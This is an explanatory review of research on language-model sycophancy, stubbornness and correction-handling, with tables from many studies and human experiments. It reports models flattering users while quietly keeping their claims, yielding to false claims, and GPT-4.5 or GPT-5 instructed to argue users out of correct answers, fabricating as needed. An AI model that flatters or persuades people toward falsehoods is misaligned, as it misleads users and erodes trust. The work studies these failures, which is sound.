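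Dunlap and colleagues tried this on two introductory physics problems with 17 combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before answering. One problem showed a picture of a ball swinging on a string and asked which of five drawn paths the ball would follow when the string broke.

| Model and reasoning effort | First answers right | Stubbornness | Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted |
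|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 37.5% | 0.76 | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-5, low | 52.5% | 0.05 or less | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-5, medium | 80% | 0.05 or less | 90% | 21% |
| GPT-5, high | 77.5% | 0.05 or less | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 32.5% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At minimal effort, GPT-5 usually got the problem wrong by itself and then rejected the correction. When a wrong answer was planted and the user argued for the right one, it accepted the correction in 6 of 40 attempts. Its stubbornness score was 0.76, and the next highest was 0.17, for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5-nano accepted every correction, right or wrong, so its perfect score for accepting right ones is not evidence of good judgement.

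Dunlap and colleagues combine the last two columns into a "selective deference" index, equal to (h + 1 − f)/2. GPT-5 scores 0.55 at minimal effort and 0.94 at high effort, while GPT-5-nano scores exactly 0.5. So GPT-5 at minimal effort and GPT-5-nano were almost equally bad at using feedback, even though one was stubborn and the other compliant.

The other problem was to find the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp. GPT-5 at minimal effort gave the best answer, which treats the ball as a rolling hollow sphere, in only 1 of 40 first attempts, but it accepted that answer every time a user argued for it. The picture in the string problem may explain why the model was harder to correct there. A model can check an argument about a rolling ball by reading it, but most of the difficulty in the string problem was seeing which arrow pointed where. Many models stated the physics correctly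 and then picked the wrong arrow, an error that a user's written argument could do little to fix.

Two problems are far too few to estimate how often GPT-5 or any other model behaves like this. Dunlap and colleagues did not calculate statistical significance and used only one form of rebuttal. The result shows that a model can lack the relevant knowledge and still resist correction on one problem, yet accept correction readily on another, so a single stubbornness score for a model could mislead.

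### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues looked for the causes of such behaviour by measuring a model's confidence before and after it received advice, and by varying whether the model could see its own first answer (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025).

A language model's only record of its first answer is the text of the conversation, so an experimenter can delete the answer from it. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said. Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They first asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was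 right.

The researchers then asked the model the same question again. In some trials the conversation showed the model's first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. The new message also described a second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and said that this adviser agreed, that it disagreed, or that its answer was hidden. The researchers invented the adviser and chose its answers to suit each condition, so the experiment tests whether the model gives advice the weight it deserves rather than whether it accepts the truth.

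When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. Its confidence in the answer was about 21 points too high, though it had received no new information. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right on average. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of seeing the earlier answer a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who also tend to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

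The bias also made the model harder to correct. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85% of trials if its first answer was hidden, but in only 39% if it was visible.

Gemma showed the opposite bias in how much it changed its confidence. An ideal reasoner would combine its own confidence with the adviser's accuracy, using the same formula that gives the odds when a user and an assistant disagree. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as that formula warrants when the adviser disagreed, but only about 1.1 times as much when the adviser agreed. It also switched answers much more readily than an ideal reasoner, which, when choosing between two options, would switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded its confidence in its own answer.

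| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because the model usually abandoned answers it was 70% sure of when an adviser that was right half the time disagreed. On a two-option question, such an adviser is no better than chance, so its opinion should change nothing.

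The model also gave contrary advice too much weight when its first answer was visible. After allowing for the boost from seeing that answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's confidence moved twice as far as it should have. The two biases then have opposite effects, and the strength of the advice determines which is larger. The following figures assume the averages apply to every question. Suppose the model is 75% confident.

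| Adviser who disagrees | Warranted confidence | Fall, doubled | Plus 21 points for seeing its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 67% | 17 points | 79% |
| 80% accurate | 43% | 64 points | 32% |

The model ends up more confident than it started after weak contrary advice, and less confident than it should be after strong advice. It can therefore look stubborn or too easily swayed, depending on which exchange someone sees. Across all trials in which the model saw its own answer and the adviser disagreed, it was overconfident by about 9 points on average.

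In an ordinary chat, the assistant's first answer is always visible, so the choice-supportive bias always applies. But real users have no stated accuracy, and a model may treat a person's objection differently from another model's. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed both biases. Its o1-preview showed the choice-supportive bias, but the researchers could not test it for the other bias because they had no access to the probabilities needed to measure its confidence.

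One side experiment comes closer to the basic design. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, but the researchers replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own and correct, so it wasn't simply copying what it appeared to have said. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though the trials include some in which the adviser endorsed the error.

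### Polite replies that keep the claim

These experiments record a model's final answer, but a user sees the whole reply, which may sound like a concession when it isn't one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Edinburgh, separated the final answer from how the reply sounds. The researchers had 14 models answer 210 questions that asked for a fact, an explanation or advice, then challenged each answer with objections that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model sorted the resulting 32,340 replies into categories.

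The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. Yet they validated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising the objection or expressing agreement, and openly pushed back in only 2%. They explicitly apologised in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they still kept the claim in full. They apologised in 42% of replies to stronger objections and 22.5% of replies to mild ones.

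In the letter-writer's case, such a reply might read, "You're right to double-check, and I'm sorry for the confusion. The governor is Tom Wolf." A user could easily believe that the assistant had reconsidered its answer when it hadn't. The reply could even be more persuasive than a blunt refusal, but the study had no human users, so it could not test this.

The 65% doesn't measure stubbornness, because keeping a claim is an error only if the claim is false, and here it seldom was. Alnasser and colleagues checked the first answers to the fact questions and estimate that about 96% were correct. Only about 350 of the 8,820 replies to challenges on those questions can therefore have followed a wrong answer, and they don't report separately what the models did in those cases. After a correct answer, the worrying replies are the ones that gave up the claim. The explanations and advice can't be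 checked in the same way because they have no single right answer.

The objections also included no alternative answer, so we can infer little from the study about how these models would treat a user who said "Shapiro, since January 2023". Tran's results suggest that including one could make a large difference.

Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. When the user flatly said that the answer was wrong, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, whereas the same DeepSeek model kept it 25 points less often. More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to keep their claims. The finer categories are less reliable than the headline figures, because the model that sorted the replies agreed with a human expert about what had happened to the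 claim in only 71% of a sample. They agreed more often about whether the assistant had kept or dropped its claim.

### When the correction is a text

A user can try to correct an assistant by pasting in a news report. Researchers study this as a conflict between memory (what the model learned in training) and context (the text it is given).

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found a model's consistent answer to a question, then gave the model a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer. Some contradictions were plausible and came from questions on which real sources support different answers, while others were absurd. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might say that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one might say that a dance party did.

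When Sun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. When they told the models to ignore the passage and rely on memory, the passage interfered with their answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89% with a passage that agreed, 72% with an absurd contradiction, and 34% with a plausible one. Copying a sentence from the passage was the only task that the conflict hardly affected.

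Instructions only partly control which source a model uses. An assistant told to trust the user's documents may still answer from memory, and seems most likely to do so when a document's claims are implausible given the model's training. This is a sensible way to reject nonsense, but true news of events after training ended can also seem implausible. For many chatbots, a report that the United States had captured Venezuela's president would have been an example.

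*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) used much shorter texts. It gave 31 models a statement like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to answer from memory more than smaller ones, though this varied a lot between model families. 17 of the 31 also answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more. If the same holds for people in office, an assistant would be hardest to correct about the best-known officeholders, whose names it has seen most often.

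Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it, typically by about 19 points. A user who is right should therefore have more success with a pasted article than with a bare statement. The wording of the question sometimes mattered even more. Asking Qwen3-14B to complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of answering an ordinary question changed how often it relied on memory by 95 points, so its choice between memory and the supplied text isn't stable across phrasings.

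Every statement in that experiment was false, so the larger models were right to resist. The experiment doesn't show whether they resisted because they detected the falsehoods or because they generally favour their memory over what a user says. If a user stated a true but recent fact, the models would accept it under the first explanation and resist it under the second.

### How the wording of a user's belief changes the outcome

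In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) kept the claim the same and varied how the user expressed it. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 styles each, about 66,000 statements in total, and tested 16 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. For each statement, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and whether the real fact was true. They counted the statement as persuasive only if the model accepted the false claim and rejected the real fact, and they excluded facts the model hadn't already known.

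Averaged over the models, these styles were more persuasive than chance would predict:

- talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- formal language
- appeals to an authority, such as the World Factbook
- suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")
- emotional appeals

Hedged statements ("might be"), questions ("Isn't London the capital of France?"), counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive than average.

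Some of these differences make sense. People who hedge are probably wrong more often than people who don't, and a named reference work is better evidence than a brother's opinion. An assistant should consider both when estimating how likely the user is to be right. But neither formal language nor calling the assistant "sweetie" is evidence about a fact such as the capital of France.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that they used only incorrect claims, so their results don't show how often a model would reject a true claim in each style. If the pattern carries over to true claims, the users most likely to be wrongly corrected are those who know the answer but state it tentatively. "Isn't it Shapiro now?" is a natural way to correct someone politely, and questions were among the least persuasive styles in this experiment.

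Tran's results suggest that a mild hedge may do little harm in an ongoing conversation, as long as the user gives the right answer. "I think it's" followed by the right answer changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 29.5% of all questions, slightly more than the average for wordings that gave the answer. "I think you might be off", which doesn't give the answer, did so on 4.5%.

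## Whether training against flattery makes models reject true corrections

A common way to make a model less sycophantic is to train it on conversations in which the user is wrong. The model may learn to tell true claims from false ones, or it may only learn to discount what users say, and a test in which every user is wrong can't distinguish the two.

The evaluation in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) doesn't show whether trained models still accept true corrections. The researchers took ordinary questions, added a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trained models to answer as they had without that preference. They then measured how often a model picked the user's wrong suggestion, and how accurate it was on questions with no suggestion. A model that ignored every suggestion, including true corrections, would do well on both measures.

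Suppose a model accepts 80% of true corrections and 60% of false ones. If users are right half the time, the model ends up right in 60% of disagreements. Training that lowers both acceptance rates by 40 percentage points leaves that figure at 60%, while training that lowers only the rate for false corrections by 40 points raises it to 80%.

### When the user offers the right answer

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether remedies for sycophancy make models reject accurate information. They used three open models of about 7 billion parameters and collected 1,000 cases in which models had first answered wrongly. They added a tentative correction to each question, "I think the answer is" followed by the right answer and "I am not sure", and counted how often the model accepted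 it.

| Remedy | LLaMA2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| A prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models had learned from artificial examples of disagreeing with users' incorrect claims. They rejected more than half of the valid corrections and were still not very good at resisting false claims. On a separate set of questions, Qwen2.5 answered 56.7% truthfully when the question contained no false claim, but only 11.5% when it did. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 21.6%, reinforcement learning on final answers to 37.0%, and SMART to 50.3%. The step-by-step prompt lowered it to 7.5%, so the model's high acceptance of true corrections under that prompt mostly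 reflects a tendency to accept any claim.

SMART did well on both measures. It has the model explore several lines of reasoning, with more branches where the model is uncertain, and scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer:

reward for a step = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

Reinforcement learning then favours reasoning made of useful steps that ends in a correct answer. It rewards the model for getting closer to the truth, whereas the fine-tuning examples rewarded disagreement itself. This may explain why SMART did not make the models dismissive. Its training also left them somewhat dependent on how the user worded the challenge. LLaMA2 answered 51.6% of questions truthfully when the user used the wording from training, but 38.9% when the user instead said, "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect."

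Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for untreated models, so their test can't show how much fine-tuning lowered it. The step-by-step prompt is the nearest substitute, because it changes none of the model's parameters. The fine-tuned models accepted valid corrections 27 to 40 percentage points less often than models given that prompt. Every user in the test also sounded unsure. Du and colleagues found that hedged claims persuade models less, so the models might have accepted firmer corrections more often.

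### Training on pressure, on evidence and on both

Ma and colleagues measured unsupported yielding and warranted updating in the same models, before and after training. The model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user then applies pressure: "I think the answer is [a wrong one]. Are you sure?" If it is wrong, it receives a short text that supports the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The two rates are

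unsupported yielding = right answers changed to wrong ones under pressure / all answers that were right at first

warranted updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

The supporting text had the same wording whether it was presented as "a reference note" or as something the user thinks. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. These averages are for four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before any training.

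| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same text as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models corrected themselves less often when the evidence was presented as the user's own view. Qwen3-8B, which resisted pressure best, had one of the largest drops in its correction rate, from 81.2% to 45.6% on the fact-checking questions. A model can reasonably give such evidence somewhat less weight, but a worked solution to a mathematics problem is just as easy to check whoever offers it.

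Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. One set taught it to keep a right answer under pressure, another to update on evidence, and a third combined the two. These are the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking questions.

| Training pairs | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
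| Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only on pressure pairs made the model worse at handling disagreement. If users are right half the time and give evidence when they are, the model reaches the right answer 8 to 10 percentage points less often than before. After training on both pressure and evidence pairs, it reaches the right answer 14 to 18 points more often and keeps most of the added resistance to pressure. In this case, much of the damage came from one-sided training examples.

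On the mathematics problems, pressure-only training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's updating by 53.2 points when the worked solution was presented as the user's view, but by only 18.3 points when the same solution was presented as a reference note. The model may have learned to treat "I think" as a sign of a false claim, since the pressure messages began with those words.

The trade-off is common in these results but not universal. Pressure-only training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question type. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates fell. Ma and colleagues count any decline, however, even one of 1.2 points alongside a 28.2-point fall in yielding. On obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 41.9 points less often and updated about 10 points more often. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3-8B, the training made the model yield more.

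Training on both kinds of pair left some trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B's updating on reference notes still fell by 24.3 points on fact-checking. Training on both kinds clearly helps, but it doesn't reliably teach a small model to distinguish pressure from evidence.

### A less sycophantic model that also ignores good sources

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger commercial models. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer, which came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. For half the questions, the model's first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and for the other half the reverse was true.

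| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's 27% acceptance rate for the credible source means that it accepted at most 54% of that source's correct answers, even if it rejected every false one. Sonnet 5 accepted 98% overall, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the source's false answers. An ordinary sycophancy test would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, but the averages don't show whether Opus 5 mostly rejected false suggestions or resisted true and false ones alike.

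Opus 5 may also have changed its answers less because it was more confident in them. To control for such differences, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself under different instructions, such as to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources. The larger the drop in acceptance of users' suggestions, the larger the drop tended to be for credible sources. The correlation was 0.87 among the commercial models (1 would be a perfect correlation) and 0.90 among two small open models, where the researchers also altered internal activity.

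The researchers conclude that deference to users is largely part of a general habit of using any information in the conversation. A further experiment supports this. The researchers told models that only accuracy counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's false belief about equally often in both conditions, which is hard to explain if they were mainly seeking the user's approval. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer.

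The models did consider the quality of the support to some extent. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and an apparently credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But the models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a friend's, so the user still has some special influence.

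### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If yielding and updating rely on the same parts of a model, impairing one should affect the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting a few of each model's weights to zero.

They began with 512 examples in which the model had given in to an unsupported user. For each weight w, they estimated how much removing it would raise the model's loss ℓ on those replies, which is the same as making the replies less likely:

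predicted rise in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the rest, they removed the 1,000 with the strongest predicted effect, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user in 37.5% of its answers to new questions, down from 57.4%. Its general abilities hardly changed, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on how often it gave in. But removing the selected weights also weakened the influence of correct claims. The next table shows how much less each kind of claim moved the model towards the suggested answer, calculated from the change in that answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds the model gives it).

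| Claim | Loss of influence, Llama-3.1-8B | Loss of influence, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| True, from the user | 50% | 30% |
| True, from a reliable source | 53% | 25% |
| False, from the user | 35% | 42% |
| False, from a reliable source | 40% | 36% |

Removing the chosen weights reduced the effect of true corrections more than that of false claims in Llama, and did the reverse in Qwen. By this measure, Llama became worse at distinguishing the two and Qwen became slightly better. The damage to true corrections suggests that models rely on some of the same weights to respond to both. But the examples used to choose the weights included no true corrections or reliable sources, so the procedure did nothing to protect the weights that true corrections depend on.

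The researchers then selected 1,000 weights again, using only examples in which the model followed reliable sources. The original set included 39% of these weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on simple factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours share far more weights than they would by chance, but far fewer than they would if they were the same behaviour.

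Ma and colleagues found a larger overlap by a different method. They ranked each model's units by their influence on yielding and on updating. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 units (64% to 90%) were the same for both. The overlap fell to between 34% and 59% among the top 5,000, so the most influential units are more likely to be shared.

### Steering a model away from agreement

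Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers compare the model's internal activity when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, take the average difference as a direction, and add that direction to the activity while the model writes its reply.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with the truth. A user tells Llama-3-8B in one casual conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. If the model agrees both times, its agreement probably just reflects what the user said. The user also states facts, such as "the Earth is round", and their opposites.

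Steering against sycophancy cut the model's agreement with the factually correct statements by 20%, so it sometimes wrongly corrected a user who said, for example, that the Earth is round. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth was flat even before steering.

The steering still reduced sycophantic agreement much more than agreement with true statements. Among statements that the model had endorsed about equally often beforehand, agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics and 14% on the true facts. The tradeoff was worse when the user asked neutrally instead of as a friend. Sycophantic agreement was then only 5% before steering, so there was little to reduce, but even weaker steering cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Buchan calls the work a case study, since it covers one model and only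 six topics of settled scientific fact. The same kind of steering barely worked on a second small model.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found a starker trade-off in another small model, Qwen3-4B. The user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model had to answer without reasoning first. Without steering, it abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. Steering it strongly toward keeping its answer reduced those figures to 0% and 1.5%, and its overall accuracy did not change.

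### How far the two behaviours can come apart

Vennemeyer and colleagues provide the main evidence that a model's agreement with false claims can be changed separately from its agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, they compared the directions for the two kinds of agreement. These were almost identical in the model's early layers, with a similarity of 0.99, but nearly unrelated by layer 25, at 0.07. Steering could increase agreement with false claims while leaving agreement with true ones largely unaffected, and could reduce agreement with true claims with little effect on false ones. They found the same pattern in smaller models.

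This seems to contradict Buchan, but he also found that his model represented the two kinds of agreement differently. His steering direction came from comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so it was unlikely to affect only one kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind. Ma and colleagues tried something similar by removing from each of their directions the part it shared with the other. With that part removed, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. Some of the gains are tiny, however. The 1.3-point gain in updating for Llama-3.2-3B amounts to one question on a test of about 120.

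Giving a model room to reason can also separate the behaviours. Lee repeated the bare challenge with different limits on reply length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Reply limit | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
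| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |

With longer replies, both models corrected far more of their errors, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Lee also trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, this classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if the same tendency to change answers caused both. With long replies, it did not improve on predictions from the model's confidence alone.

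A challenge raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the losses. If a model is right at first with probability a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. A model that was right 90% of the time and had the same two rates would lose accuracy whenever users challenged it indiscriminately. These were also multiple-choice questions, where a model can find the right answer by reconsidering the other options. Tran's models had to recall open-ended trivia, and bare objections helped them much less.

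Commercial models also differ in what makes them change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations on eleven such models, with and without a line of pushback from the user. On questions of moral judgement, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user challenged it mildly without giving an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. On arithmetic, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. Kumaran and colleagues also found that one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. Together,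 these results make it unlikely that a single setting controls how open a model is to correction.

The evidence fits better with the two behaviours sharing some of their internal mechanisms than with their sharing all or none. Most of the work on models' internals used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that Vennemeyer and colleagues steered had 30 billion. Shapira and colleagues' results for commercial models show that the two behaviours change together, but not why.

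The clearest signs of separation also come from questions the model already answers correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only such questions, and Buchan used facts that Llama usually got right. A model that correctly computes 18 − 12 = 6 can compare a user's claim with its own answer, and this comparison may separate the two kinds of agreement. If the model's stored answer is wrong, such as Tom Wolf as the current governor, the same comparison would give the wrong result, because a user who says "Shapiro" contradicts that answer just as a mistaken user would. Better separation could then make the model more confident in rejecting the correction.

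Lee's last experiment shows how much the gain in accuracy depends on a model's knowledge of its own errors. Lee pushed Qwen3-4B to keep its first answer only where a classifier judged that answer right, and in some versions also pushed it to change its other answers. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the true answers to decide where to push.

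## Experiments on people who were right until an AI disagreed

A wrong correction does most of its harm when the user believes it. To find out how often that happens, experimenters ask people a question, record their answers, show them an AI's answer and let them change their own. The key figure is the share of correct first answers that people abandon when the AI wrongly disagrees. Without the first answers, experimenters couldn't tell whether the AI misled people or they were wrong from the start.

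Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to find out whether they will adopt its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions with a chatbot. In one experiment, nobody told the students the correct answers. When the chatbot disagreed with them on the fifth question, students whose chatbot had been wrong on the first four adopted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for students whose chatbot had been right on all four. Yet the first group later rated their chatbot as less accurate than the second group did.

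### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of their 15 students, participants saw the student's grades, family background and finances, made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final one. The AI was right about 11 of the 15, and participants never learned which predictions were correct.

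When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, everyone in the second group of cases had been right at first and gave up a correct answer by switching. The rate of these harmful switches was 32.3% for participants with experience of AI and 40.2% for those without. The AI still raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%.

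Some participants also saw which facts about the student had counted most in the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| AI experience, text | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 59.0% | 53.0% |

Text explanations made newcomers to AI very likely to switch, but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as without one, so they probably read at least some of it. Spillner and colleagues compared these subgroups only descriptively, and the percentages are rough. Still, a paragraph of reasons may well make an assistant's wrong correction more convincing.

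### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

Jones and colleagues tested a harder case in an experiment with 420 students. Each student first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The last question they discussed was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to be as persuasive as possible, argued for the wrong answer in a conversation of up to five minutes. Other students saw only one message, which said the wrong answer was correct.

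Students gave up their correct answer in 42% of the conversations, but after only 17% of the bare messages. The rate also depended on what happened in the four earlier rounds.

| Earlier advice | Students learned the correct answers | Gave up a right answer after a conversation | After a bare message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
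| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

People are more likely to believe an assistant when it is wrong if they can see that it is usually right. When they can't check its answers, its record makes no reliable difference, and even an assistant that has been wrong every time still persuades many of them. Much everyday use is closer to this situation, because people often ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right.

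Confidence only partly protected people from being persuaded. Pooling data from four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the chatbot would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. These estimates leave out the final questions in the table, on which students were especially confident. Hesitant users who are right are also less likely to persuade the model, since Du and colleagues found that models are less persuaded by tentative claims.

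In another experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time when arguing for a false answer on the final question, compared with 33% for human advisers. For true answers, the figures were 78% and 65%. People seem to have been better at telling true from false advice when it came from a person, though not by a statistically significant margin. One possible reason is that GPT-5 defended false answers fluently, while human advisers struggled to.

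These rates are probably higher than an honestly mistaken assistant would achieve, because Jones and colleagues told the models to win the argument and allowed them to make things up. An ordinary assistant might express doubt or concede. The models sometimes abandoned a false position despite their instructions, and when they did, they persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with them.

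The conversations also provide evidence about the polite but unyielding replies that Alnasser and colleagues described. The chatbot was more successful when its opening message included flattery. In the simplest analysis, it was less successful when it merely acknowledged the person's view, as in "that's a common thought". Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

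### Why quiz teams kept nearly all their right answers

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much milder result. The researchers ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams kept 98.0% of their right first answers and dropped 1.7% for a wrong AI suggestion.

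Much of the gap between the 1.7% and Spillner and colleagues' 34% arises because the 1.7% is a share of all right first answers, including those with which the AIs agreed, while the 34% covers only cases in which the AI wrongly disagreed. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis, fake videos and online reviews. They found that people kept a right answer in 80% of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed.

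| Study | Right answers given up when the AI wrongly disagreed | Given up as a share of all right first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 34% | About 7% |
| Berger and colleagues | 20% | About 4% |
| Gor and colleagues | Over 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer | 1.7% |

The first two figures in the last column are approximations based on the published rates. On this common measure, the quiz teams still did best, but by a factor of about two to four rather than twenty.

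The remaining difference has several likely causes. The players had competed for about three years on average, could discuss answers with teammates, and lost points for mistakes. They also watched the AIs perform over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed on the hardest questions, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Having a second AI often helped too, because a different answer was a sign that the other AI might be wrong, but it didn't help in this way when both made the same mistake.

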